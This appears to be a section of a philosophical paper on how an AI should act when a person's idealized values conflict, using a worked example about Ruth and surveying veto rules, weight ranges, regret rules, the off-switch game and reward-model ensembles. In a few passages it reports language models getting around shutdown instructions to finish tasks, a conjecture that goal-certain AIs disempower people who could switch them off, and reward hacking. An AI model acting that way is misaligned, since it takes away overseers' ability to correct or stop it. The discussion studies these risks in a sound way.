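### Objectives that leave comparisons open

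Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ranking of outcomes. His main examples compare whole populations. Imagine a group of people with excellent lives. If we make them slightly better off and add many people whose lives are barely good, the result seems no worse. If we added enough people, it also seems no worse to then give everyone the same low level of welfare, slightly above that of the people we added. Raising everyone's welfare a little is clearly an improvement. But we now have an enormous population with barely good lives, and many people think the original group was at least as good, so four plausible principles together rank the outcomes in a circle.

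A complete ranking has to break at least one of the four principles. Eckersley would leave some of the comparisons open, and he proves that at least two must stay open, because if only one did, the others together would settle it. The AI could also spread its probability over several complete rankings. Each ranking breaks at least one of the n principles in the circle, so the principles' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/n or more.

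The diner's three preferences about pizza toppings form a circle. An AI that serves her must either leave at least two of them open or give one of them at least a one-third chance of being wrong.

Each of Ruth's idealizations, by contrast, is consistent, and they conflict only with one another. A weighted sum can rank all her options without breaking any preference they share, so the theorems don't rule out a complete ranking for her. Eckersley's other argument fits her better. When people say they can't choose between two options, AI systems that learn from their answers usually infer either that the people don't know which is better or that the options are about equally good. He adds that the person may instead be torn between aims that can't be traded against each other.

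An AI that recognizes this still has to decide what to do. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, do research to break the tie, or search harder for an option that is clearly better. He considers none of these ideal. For Ruth, searching harder is promising. If she could have both treatment and the part-time research fellowship, and their scores can be added together, the combination would score 10, 7 and 6, which is higher than treatment alone under all three idealizations.

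Eckersley thinks probabilities give an AI more flexibility than open comparisons, which can leave it "torn and unable to act". Under one of his rules, the AI chooses the option most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. This would work badly for Ruth. With equal probabilities, research has a two-thirds chance of being best, community has one third, and treatment has none. If the margin is 0.3, the AI rebuilds her life around research without asking anyone. If the margin is 0.4, it asks. It never chooses to treat her illness on its own, whatever the margin, because the rule is based only on how likely each option is to be best, not on how bad a mistake would be.

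He also conjectures that a powerful AI certain of its open-ended goal will almost always try to disable or disempower other agents, but that one uncertain of its goal won't, unless those agents probably threaten a wide range of goals. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second seems doubtful. Once an AI has averaged its uncertainty into a single weighted score, it may pursue that score as relentlessly as an AI that was always certain, except that it has a reason to learn more. The exception for threatening agents is also large, since a person who can switch an AI off threatens almost any goal it might have. The veto rule is a better safeguard for Ruth's control over her own life, because one idealization that values her independence is enough to protect it.

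### What restraint costs

Someone who favours weights will object that acting only on agreement lowers expected value. At weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an AI that treats Ruth's illness because the veto rule forbids it to choose research gives up 3.3 points. On this view, the AI should include caution in the calculation. It can lower its estimates for options that might go badly wrong, allow for errors in its model of Ruth, and put a value on keeping her options open. It will then be cautious when the benefits outweigh the losses, rather than whenever any idealization opposes an option, as the veto rule requires.

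This objection is very strong if the weights are well-founded probabilities. But if nothing makes one set of weights right, the 3.3 points are the difference between two options on one of many possible scales, not a loss that Ruth will actually suffer. At weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, treatment beats research by 2.4. This reply works well for a choice between two ways of life, but it is much less convincing for the slightly better flat, which nearly every set of weights would favour.

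A more radical version of the objection is that an honest admissible set might be so wide that the idealizations never all approve of anything, not even feeding Ruth. This depends partly on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose an AI has delivered her meals for years, and one ascetic idealization objects to every meal. The veto rule forbids the AI to bring her any food if the default is no delivery, and forbids it to stop if the default is the usual routine. The designers would surely choose the second default, but they would then be siding against the ascetic before the rule applied.

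## Are there rules between full weights and none?

Designers who can't defend one exact set of weights may still be sure that some weights are wrong. For instance, they might be sure that an ascetic idealization shouldn't get enough weight to rule out dinner, without knowing exactly how little it should get. They could then give the AI a range of weightings and let it act on the judgments that hold under every weighting in the range. The theorem of Danan and colleagues allows this, because its set of weightings can contain just one, all of them, or anything in between.

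### A range of weightings

Suppose the designers give the Ruth who moved back and forth a weight of 0.3. The other two share the remaining 0.7, and the designers are sure only that each should get at least 0.2. The possible weightings then run in a straight line from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Each option's score changes steadily along the line, so its lowest score is at one of the ends.

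| Option | Score at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | Lowest score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat her illness | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Rebuild her life around research | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Rebuild her life around community | 1.7 | 6.8 | 1.7 |

Every weighting in the range ranks treatment, research and community above doing nothing. So if an AI may make any change that every weighting favours, it may rebuild Ruth's life around either research or community, which the veto rule forbids. The community-first Ruth still gives research −6, but she never has more than half the weight, so the other two outweigh her. Using a range stops a single idealization from blocking everything, but it doesn't settle the choice between research and community, because research ranks higher at one end of the range and community at the other.

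The ends of the range are also arbitrary. If it included weights above 0.6 for the community-first Ruth, research would score below zero at those weights and the AI could no longer choose it. Like Carr, Rinard (2013) makes this objection to ranges of credence in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*. She argues that letting probability functions belong to the range by degrees doesn't help, because there is no good answer to where the degree first rises above zero. She suggests using a range only to rule out what is outside it, without taking a position on what is inside. Ruth's designers could follow this by including every weighting they can't clearly exclude, but the weightings in a wider range would agree on less.

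If the weights are probabilities, a limited range at least allows the AI to learn, which the full range from 0 to 1 can prevent. Rinard imagines an urn in which either all the marbles are green or only a tenth are. Someone starts with the full range as her credence that they are all green, then sees four billion draws, all green. She updates each probability in the range, but the updated probabilities still fill the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem belief inertia.

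On the narrower range, which gives the community-first Ruth a weight between 0.2 and 0.5, Ruth's trial month in a close community would bring all the weightings into agreement. The month had an 80 percent chance of giving the right answer, so a favourable reaction would raise that weight to between 0.5 and 0.8, and every weighting would then put community first. After an unfavourable reaction, every weighting would put research first.

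### The best worst case

If the AI has to decide without a trial month, it needs a way to choose when the weightings in its range rank the options differently. In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for maxmin expected utility, the rule that Elga's argument about the two bets did not defeat. Someone who follows it chooses the option whose lowest expected utility, across her set of probability functions, is highest. Ruth's AI can apply the same rule using weightings in place of probability functions. It then chooses treatment, whose lowest score, 3.9, is the highest of any option, although no weighting in the range ranks treatment first.

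That changes if the AI can toss a coin to choose between research and community. The toss scores 4.45 at one end of the range and 4.3 at the other, so it beats treatment under every weighting in the range. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms encourage such mixtures, since one of them requires a person who finds two options equally good to find a mixture of them at least as good as either. Designers who don't want a coin to determine Ruth's way of life would have to forbid such tosses separately. They could also widen the range, which currently fixes the middle weight at 0.3 and so excludes weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, where treatment scores 4.5 and the coin toss 3.25.

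The best-worst-case rule requires the idealizations to share a zero as well as a unit. Adding ten to all the research-first Ruth's scores doesn't change the AI's choice under a single weighting, but under this rule it raises treatment's lowest score to 6.2 and community's to 6.7, so the AI switches to community. Using Ruth's present life as the zero is natural, but it is still a convention.

A badly placed zero can put one idealization in complete control. Suppose the AI drops the range and judges each option by the lowest score that any of the three idealizations gives it. If someone has subtracted 30 from all the scores of the Ruth who moved back and forth, hers are always the lowest, so the AI chooses the research life she likes best and ignores the other two idealizations. Puppe and Schlag (2006) study a similar case, in which some states of the world always have lower payoffs than the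 others. They show that the classic axioms for the best-worst-case rule no longer require that rule in this case, and that a rule that ignores the bad states also satisfies them.

### One ranking to justify and another to act on

The AI could separate what it can justify from what it does when it has to choose. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give one person two rankings. Her justified ranking contains the preferences she could convince others are right. It has gaps, because it ranks one option above another only when the first is better under every probability function in a set. Her working ranking has no gaps and contains preferences that nobody could convince her are wrong.

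Two conditions connect the rankings. Consistency requires the working ranking to keep every preference in the justified one. Caution requires it to rank a certain option at least as high as an uncertain one, unless she can justify the judgment that the uncertain option is at least as good. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, together with more standard axioms, these conditions make the working ranking follow the best-worst-case rule, using the same set of probability functions as the justified ranking.

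For Ruth's AI, the justified ranking puts treatment, research and community above doing nothing and leaves the other comparisons open. The working ranking orders all four options by their lowest scores: treatment, research, community, doing nothing. The AI could act by itself on the justified ranking and consult Ruth before relying on the rest of the working ranking. This answers the objection that an AI with gaps in its ranking can't decide, though some of its decisions would have less support than others.

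Caution is a very strong condition, though. Suppose the AI could instead find Ruth a quieter flat that every idealization scores at 2. Research scores higher than 2 along 96 percent of the line of weightings and reaches 7.2 at one end, but falls to 1.8 at the other. Caution therefore requires the working ranking to put the flat above research.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too extreme. If a person drops Caution and keeps Consistency, her working ranking can use a smaller set than her justified one. If the working ranking also satisfies independence, the smaller set contains just one probability function, which for Ruth's AI would mean a single weighting. Someone who finds that too arbitrary can keep several functions, but still has to choose which ones. Gilboa and colleagues write that even what counts as hard evidence is ultimately subjective, like the choice of a significance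 level in statistics. Girlanda's *From Preferences to Choice* (2014) extends their model to a person who considers several ways of filling the gaps, and whose attitude toward them affects the result.

### The smallest regret

Minimax regret chooses an option without needing a range of weightings. For each idealization, the AI calculates an option's regret, which is how many points it scores below that idealization's top option. The AI then chooses the option whose largest regret across the idealizations is smallest.

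| Option | Research-first | Back and forth | Community-first | Greatest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 12 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Treat her illness | 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Rebuild her life around research | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Rebuild her life around community | 17 | 2 | 0 | 17 |

The AI chooses treatment, and would rather do nothing than choose either new life. Comparing regrets requires a shared unit but not a shared zero. Adding ten to all of one idealization's scores leaves her regrets unchanged, because her favourite's score also rises by ten. But the AI compares 8 of the research-first Ruth's points with 18 of the community-first Ruth's, so the size of each point matters. If someone triples the community-first Ruth's scores, treatment's greatest regret rises to 21 and research's to 54, while community's stays at 17, so the AI switches to community. The designers' choice of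 units therefore has much the same effect as the weights they avoided choosing.

The choice can also depend on options that the AI rejects. Suppose Ruth could join a strict commune, which scores −10, 0 and 24. The community-first Ruth now has an option she likes much more, so treatment's greatest regret rises to 19. Community's greatest regret is still 17, while the commune's is 22 and research's is 30. The AI therefore switches from treatment to community just because the commune is available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this kind of dependence on irrelevant options to identify ambiguity, which is uncertainty that a single probability function can't represent.

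Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, attach weights to the probability functions in a set because someone who updates each function separately doesn't always learn properly. In Ruth's case, the AI would multiply each regret by the idealization's weight before finding the greatest. This would let it give the community-first Ruth less weight after discovering that loneliness had influenced her. If the other two have a weight of 1 and she has 0.5, the AI still chooses treatment. If she has 0.4, research's greatest weighted regret falls to 7.2 and the AI chooses research. The switch happens at about 0.44, and it would be hard to justify a weight on either side of that.

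### Higher stakes, wider agreement

The amount of agreement an AI needs could depend on how important the decision is. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) describes a person with several sets of rankings, each inside the next. The smallest contains the rankings she finds most plausible, and each larger set adds less plausible ones. The more important the decision, the larger the set she consults. She chooses an option only if every ranking in that set places it at least as high as all the alternatives. If no option meets this condition, she defers the decision if she can. For example, a secretary may handle most of her boss's business but leave certain decisions to him.

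Ruth's AI could use the middle weighting of 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35 for trivial decisions, the range from the table for moderately important ones, and every possible weighting for anything that would change her life. The slightly better flat, which the veto rule forbade, scores 1.58 at one end of the range and 0.95 at the other, so the AI could arrange the move. The brain implant scores 8.5 at one end and −2 at the other, so it would fail even as a moderately important decision. Treatment passes with every possible weighting if the only alternative is doing nothing. This approach keeps the veto rule's protection against large, divisive changes and handles small gains more sensibly.

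Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, applies the idea to beliefs and uses it to answer the charge that the best-worst-case rule is too cautious. Someone betting a billion dollars on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn may want to consider every possible mix of colours, but she needn't when betting one dollar. People can reasonably differ about how much to consider, which Hill regards as a difference in taste or values. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same beliefs and the same confidence in them, but for the billion-dollar bet Ann allows the probability of black to be anything from 0 to 1, while Bob considers only the range from 0.25 to 0.75. For public decisions, Hill would have experts report how confident they are and policymakers decide how cautious to be.

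Similarly, Ruth could decide how cautious her AI should be, because she knows better than its designers how much risk she wants it to take with her life. But someone still has to measure the stakes, and the 2012 paper takes the importance of a decision as given. Losing touch with her friends would be a disaster for the community-first Ruth but a minor inconvenience for the research-first one. If the AI uses the highest stakes that any idealization sees, one that sees high stakes everywhere could make every decision important. If it averages the stakes, it has to weight the idealizations before it can choose a set of weights for them. An AI could also split one change of life into thirty changes, each small enough to require little agreement.

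When the AI can't defer, Hill would have it find the largest set on which some option is best, and choose that option. This can be a very weak basis for a decision. At the middle weighting, research leads community by 4.5 to 4.25, but shifting 0.01 of the weight from the research-first Ruth to the community-first one puts community ahead. If the AI's sets are ranges centred on the middle weighting, it would still choose research. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) describes two ways to choose when preferences are incomplete. One relies only on beliefs held with enough confidence, and the other uses all of one's beliefs, however weak. So even someone who accepts the rule about stakes has to decide how to act when it gives no answer.

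### Supermajorities

The AI could also require less than unanimity and act when, say, at least 90 of 100 idealizations approve. If each again has an independent 95 percent chance of approving, at least 90 will approve about 99 percent of the time, so such a threshold would largely prevent the paralysis caused by a large admissible set. Hill mentions a related rule from research on fuzzy preferences, which come in degrees. It allows a person to choose an option if her preference for it over each alternative reaches some fixed degree.

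With only three idealizations, the exact threshold matters a lot. If the AI needs two thirds of them to agree, it can rebuild Ruth's life around research, because two of the three prefer research to every other option. If it needs 70 percent, all three must agree, and treatment is again the only change it can make.

The result also depends on how the AI counts. If it counts the community-first Ruth who read books and the one who had conversations as two idealizations instead of one, support for research falls from two thirds to a half, and support for community over doing nothing rises from two thirds to three quarters. The AI could add up weights instead of counting idealizations. It would then need to justify the weights, but it still wouldn't need a common scale, because it would only ask which option each idealization prefers. Ignoring how strongly each one prefers it is also a weakness,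 because ten idealizations that foresee a catastrophe would have no more influence than ten with a mild objection.

Supermajorities can lead to cycles too. Each of Ursula's swaps had the support of two thirds of her theories, but she ended up with something that they all ranked below her starting point. To rule out cycles among n options, the AI needs a threshold above (n − 1)/n. Each idealization ranks the options consistently, so it must oppose at least one step of any cycle. In a cycle of n steps, at least one step must therefore be opposed by 1/n or more of the idealizations. The threshold has to be above 75 percent for four options and above 99 percent for 100 options, which is close to unanimity again.

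### Weights as tie-breakers

The AI could use weights only to choose among the options that pass the veto rule. For example, the veto rule permits both treatment and the part-time research fellowship, which scores 6, 4 and 1. With equal weights, treatment wins by 4 to 3.67, but with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the fellowship wins by 4.4 to 3.9. The weights are as arbitrary as before, but they can do much less harm. A bad choice of weights may give her the worse of two improvements, but it can't make the AI choose something that any of her idealizations ranks below the default. The idealizations could instead bargain over which improvement to make, but the result would depend on what happens if they fail to agree.

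Economists have used a similar structure to describe how people's choices depend on what they already have. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) proposed a theory that allows for this bias. In *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2014), a person maximizes utility, but her starting point limits the options she considers. They were explaining behaviour, so the model gives no reason to think the limits are good ones.

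If every weight is above zero, applying the undominated rule before the weights makes no difference. The option with the highest weighted score is always undominated, because any option that all the idealizations preferred to it would score even higher. Applying the veto rule first can change which option the AI chooses, but the choice is still undominated, because any option that all the idealizations preferred to it would also pass the veto and have a higher score.

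As long as the default is Ruth's present life, research and community both fail the veto, so this combination doesn't use weights to choose between them. The AI would leave that choice to her. But if her illness were about to become disabling and the AI couldn't treat it, both lives would pass the veto, and the AI would use the weights to choose one for her.

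## What have tests of AI systems with uncertain objectives shown?

Most research on AI systems with uncertain objectives is about what people want now. The AI observes someone's choices, tries to infer her utilities from them, and may have to act before it is sure. Nobody seems to have tested the weighted rule or the veto rule on a real person's idealizations. Some results from this research still apply, because an AI with several candidate utility functions can do the same calculations whether they describe Ruth's present preferences or her idealized ones. But these studies usually assume that the person knows what she wants, so the AI can learn it from her, whereas the present Ruth doesn't know what she would want after years of reflection.

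### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an AI that tries to maximize a person's utility but isn't sure what she wants. It has some action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or let her decide whether it goes ahead. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth U, which she knows and the AI doesn't. A rational person lets the AI go ahead only if U is above 0, so letting her decide is worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger:

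E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over everything the AI thinks possible. The AI never loses by leaving the decision to her, and it gains if U could be on either side of zero.

Suppose one of Ruth's three idealizations is correct and Ruth somehow knows which, but the AI gives each a probability of one third. If the AI rebuilds her life around research without asking, the expected value is 4.67. If it asks first, she accepts in the first two cases and refuses in the third, so the expected value is (12 + 8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 6.67. Asking about treatment adds no value, because she would accept it in every case.

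The advantage shrinks if Ruth makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking about research is worth 6.67 − 8.67e, so it is better than acting at once only if e is below about 23 percent. The present Ruth could easily be wrong more often than that when asked about her idealized values.

As with the trial month, the AI gains from asking Ruth only if the weights are probabilities. If they instead set how much authority each idealization has, the off-switch game gives the AI no reason to ask her, even though her idealizations disagree sharply.

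### Learning from noisy choices

Later work explained how the AI becomes uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated the problem as a game in which chance determines the value of the action. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version assumes an irrational person always picks the worse option, and that its AI doesn't learn from the person's preferences.

In their own version, the person starts with a randomly chosen utility function and tendency to make mistakes. She sends the AI a list of her choices between pairs of options. The AI uses the list to work out how probable each possible utility function is, then proposes a change to what she would otherwise do. It can make the change at once, leave things as they are, or defer to her. Economists call this a signalling game, because one player has private information and the other must infer it from a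 message.

The person compares the utilities of the options with a random error added to each. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, she picks the better of two options 76 percent of the time when it is better by 1 point, and 98 percent when it is better by 3. Benavoli and colleagues prove when deferring to her is the AI's best choice.

| | The AI has no uncertainty about her utilities | The AI is uncertain |
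|---|---|---|
| She makes no mistakes | Deferring ties with the better alternative | Deferring is always best |
| She makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | It depends on the amounts |

An AI that is certain about its objective has no incentive to consult a person who makes mistakes, because it treats its own answer as correct even when that answer is wrong.

In the remaining case, let m be the improvement the AI expects from its proposal, q the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that improvement, and σ the standard deviation of the person's errors. Compared with leaving things as they are, deferring is worth

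m × Φ(m/s) + (q²/s) × φ(m/s), where s = √(q² + 2σ²)

Φ(m/s) is the probability that she accepts, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The second term is the extra value the AI gets because she is more likely to accept when the improvement is large. Suppose m and σ are both 1, so acting at once is worth 1. Deferring is then worth 1.26 if q is 2, so the AI should ask, but only 0.91 if q is 1, so the AI should act.

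Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and calculated what the AI would do. One version of the AI kept only its best estimate of the utilities, much as an ordinary neural network would, and it never deferred. Three other versions tracked their uncertainty using approximations that differed in quality and in how much computation they required, but they made similar decisions.

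The first result follows from the theorem, so the simulations could hardly have contradicted it. The second is more informative because it suggests that even a rough estimate of uncertainty is much better than none. But the simulated people made the kind of mistakes assumed in the model, and real people may not make the same kind.

If asking also carries a penalty, an AI with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who is always right, and an uncertain AI defers only when the expected benefit is larger than the penalty. In Ruth's example, asking about research gained 2 points, so the AI would stop asking if the penalty were more than that. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep supervising an AI not to penalize it for sending them messages.

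If the AI maximizes expected benefit, given that Ruth can refuse, it proposes research, which is worth 6.67, against 6 for community and 4 for treatment. If it instead makes the proposal she is most likely to accept, it chooses treatment. Benavoli and colleagues call the second strategy "corporate" because it leads to many exchanges over time, which benefits companies that charge for each use. In this case, though, it makes the same choice as the veto rule.

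Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can fail if the AI and the person have different beliefs about the world. Such differences are normal when an AI idealizes someone's values. Ruth might refuse treatment only because she thinks it doesn't work, just as Fred asked for box A because he was wrong about the diamond.

### Forced choices and incomparable options

Developers often train AI systems by showing people two answers and making them pick one. The earlier result that such choices can make a rational person look irrational comes with a formula. Suppose someone has two utility functions and settles each forced choice by weighting them, but the weight on the first varies from one choice to the next, with an average of t and a standard deviation of τ. The probability that she picks x over y is approximately

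Φ([t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] ÷ [τ × |d₁ − d₂|])

where d₁ and d₂ are the number of points by which x beats y on each function.

With the research-first and community-first Ruths, t at 0.5 and τ at 0.1, Ruth almost always picks treatment over doing nothing, because both functions favour it by similar amounts. When she chooses between research and community, d₁ is 17 and d₂ is −18, so she picks research about 44 percent of the time. An AI that assumes she has one utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes. If it also relies on a single best estimate, it will never defer to her, even on the choice between two ways of life.

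Eckersley had made the related point that when an AI learns one complete ranking from human feedback, the conflicts between people's principles remain, because their choices contain those conflicts.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they can't choose, and having the AI learn several utility functions. They prove that deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is then never dominated, whether or not the AI is uncertain. They expect the AI to defer more often, since several functions are harder to estimate than one. Their 1,000 simulations didn't test this, because each used only one utility function.

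Guaranteeing that an action is not dominated is weaker than guaranteeing that it is best. The person in this model accepts a proposal only if it is better than the status quo, which amounts to following the veto rule. If the AI proposes research and defers to Ruth, she refuses, and both idealizations score 0. If it acts at once, the scores are 12 and −6. Neither result dominates the other, so an AI following the undominated rule could rebuild her life without asking. Benavoli and colleagues have the AI take no action when its options are incomparable, which prevents this but again relies on a default.

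A person may also be unable to choose because two options are too similar to tell apart. The AI should respond differently in that case, since picking either one would do her little harm. A small improvement to one option would often be enough for her to choose it, but not for someone who is torn.

Some critics argue that an AI should learn with sets of probabilities because it may lack the evidence for precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that how an AI learns is separate from what it learns, and that an AI with precise probabilities can learn that a person's preferences have gaps. For example, Ruth's AI could be 90 percent sure that the community-first Ruth would object to a new job, without deciding how much her objection should count against the other two. So the veto rule needs no weights on idealizations, but it may still need probabilities for predictions about them.

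Uncertainty about objectives may not be enough to make an AI obey an order to stop. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction so they could finish a task. A fixed reward for obedience can fail because the value of tasks adds up. A 20-point bonus outweighs one 12-point task but not two. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking obedience to shutdown instructions above all tasks, however many there are. Ruth could then stop her AI whatever weights it used. Absolute priority is harder to apply to vaguer rules, since a strict ban on killing might stop an AI from ever driving a car.

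### Averaging reward models or following the most pessimistic

Developers sometimes combine several estimates of what people want when they train language models. They use people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to get high scores. The language model may eventually produce answers that the reward model overrates, a problem called overoptimization.

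In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues train several reward models and combine their scores. One method takes the average, which resembles the weighted rule with equal weights. Another takes the lowest score, which resembles the best-worst-case rule. The made-up scores below show how each can go wrong.

| Answer | Each of four models | Fifth model | Average | Lowest |
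|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A, which all five score correctly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B, which the fifth overrates | 3 | 20 | 6.4 | 3 |
| C, which the fifth underrates | 8 | 2 | 6.8 | 2 |

Between A and B, the average favours B because of one model's mistake, while the lowest score correctly favours A. Between A and C, the average correctly favours C, while the lowest score favours A. Choosing by the lowest score therefore protects against a model that scores an option too high, but one model that scores an option too low can be enough to rule it out.

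Researchers still use the pessimistic method. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The paper derives several estimates of the reward and optimizes the lowest.

Neither method can remove a mistake that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this limits averaging. If J models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

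J ÷ [1 + (J − 1) × ρ]

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than 2.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal a shared mistake either. If every model overrates an answer by 4 points, the scores are the same as if the answer were 4 points better, and even the lowest score is 4 points too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be told apart from the scores alone without further assumptions, so developers need an outside check. They suggest two independent measures of quality, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge. They also report an earlier finding that using disagreement to choose which examples to learn from worked no better than choosing at random.

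Searching through more candidate answers makes the problem worse, because the search tends to find the ones the models overrate. The part of Afrin and Shihab's upper limit that depends on the search grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises that part by 73 percent. Simulations with 120 combinations of settings and tests of real models supported their theory.

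Ruth's AI may have the same weakness if it uses one model of her to predict all her idealizations. If that model overestimates how much she enjoys company, the AI might predict that she would welcome a flatshare under every idealization, when in fact she would hate it under all of them. The veto rule would let the AI go ahead, because the rule protects her only when at least one prediction is right. Unanimity is better evidence if the AI makes the predictions in different ways.

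But the success of averaging or pessimism with reward models is weak evidence about which rule suits Ruth. Reward models all estimate the same thing, so an outlier is probably mistaken, and developers can put the scores on a common scale by comparing them with an outside measure of quality. An idealization, by contrast, may differ from the others and still be legitimate, and there is no obvious outside measure to calibrate it against.

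### Planning and asking questions

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) applied minimax regret to planning problems with many steps, where each action affects what can happen next. The planner starts with only limits on the possible rewards. It finds the plan with the smallest worst-case regret, then asks the user questions that narrow the limits. In the experiments, this produced nearly optimal plans without a complete description of what the user wanted.

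Treatment had the smallest worst regret for Ruth, at 8. If an answer ruled out the community-first idealization, the AI could choose research with no regret. Ruling out the research-first one would reduce the worst regret from choosing community to only 2. Ruling out the Ruth who moved back and forth would leave the smallest worst regret at 8. So the AI can use regret to decide which questions are worth asking, provided that an honest answer could rule out an idealization.

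### Simulating a person's reflection

No published study seems to have simulated one real person's reflection along several paths and measured whether the results agree. This would be the most direct test of how often an AI would face conflicting idealizations. Formal models give some indirect evidence. In Freivogel's model of reflective equilibrium, an agent starts with judgments about up to seven sentences and breaks ties at random, so the same starting point can lead to different results.

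Of the 13,621 starting points that led to at least one full equilibrium, 77 percent led to only one. Freivogel also compared 2,444 pairs of different starting points in which each point led to a single equilibrium. Only 27 percent of the pairs reached the same one. The share of pairs that were compatible, meaning that an agent could accept both sets of judgments without contradiction, rose from 7 percent before reflection to 31 percent afterwards, though 17 percent of the pairs that began compatible ended up in conflict. This fits the idea that Ruth's idealizations would partly agree, but the test used only seven sentences and randomly generated arguments, which are far simpler than a human life.

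Simulations of real people have so far predicted their present answers. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built "digital twins", which are language models instructed to answer as a particular person would, from more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The twins were right 72 percent of the time on average, which is about 88 percent of the rate at which people's earlier answers matched their later ones. In one of the tests in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), the twins predicted fewer than 60 percent of individual choices. They also didn't reproduce the attraction effect, in which people choose an option more often when a clearly worse version of it is available. If twins are less sensitive than people to how a choice is presented, simulated reflection could look more stable than real reflection.

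*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) comes closer to simulating reflection. Two simulated characters who disagreed about a moral dilemma argued for up to five turns, rating their position on a five-point scale after each. Their traits, including age, nationality and political ideology, significantly affected the outcome. But these were different characters trying to persuade each other. Researchers could adapt the design for Ruth by using two versions of her that differ only in what they learned first.

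Other studies examine which values AI systems end up with after their own reflection. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote the prompts that guide them, in 54 runs. For each pair of final prompts, the researchers calculated what share of the kinds of value mentioned in either prompt appeared in both. This share averaged 58.7% for pairs from the same model and 47.6% for pairs from different models. So even a single model didn't reliably end up with the same values. However, the measure relied on keywords, and some models deleted most of what they started with, including one run that ended with a prompt of eight words.

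*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) connects reflective equilibrium in language models with greater accuracy and truthfulness. Greater accuracy would help an AI correct Ruth's factual mistakes, but her three idealizations disagree even though they have the same information.

Even if simulated Ruths did agree, each might have stopped changing her mind only because she was repeating herself. *The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that language models that keep evaluating their own answers without outside input increasingly just rephrase earlier conclusions. Checking against something independent helped, but only temporarily. Researchers would have to keep giving a simulated Ruth new evidence, and people to argue with, to find out whether her conclusions were stable.
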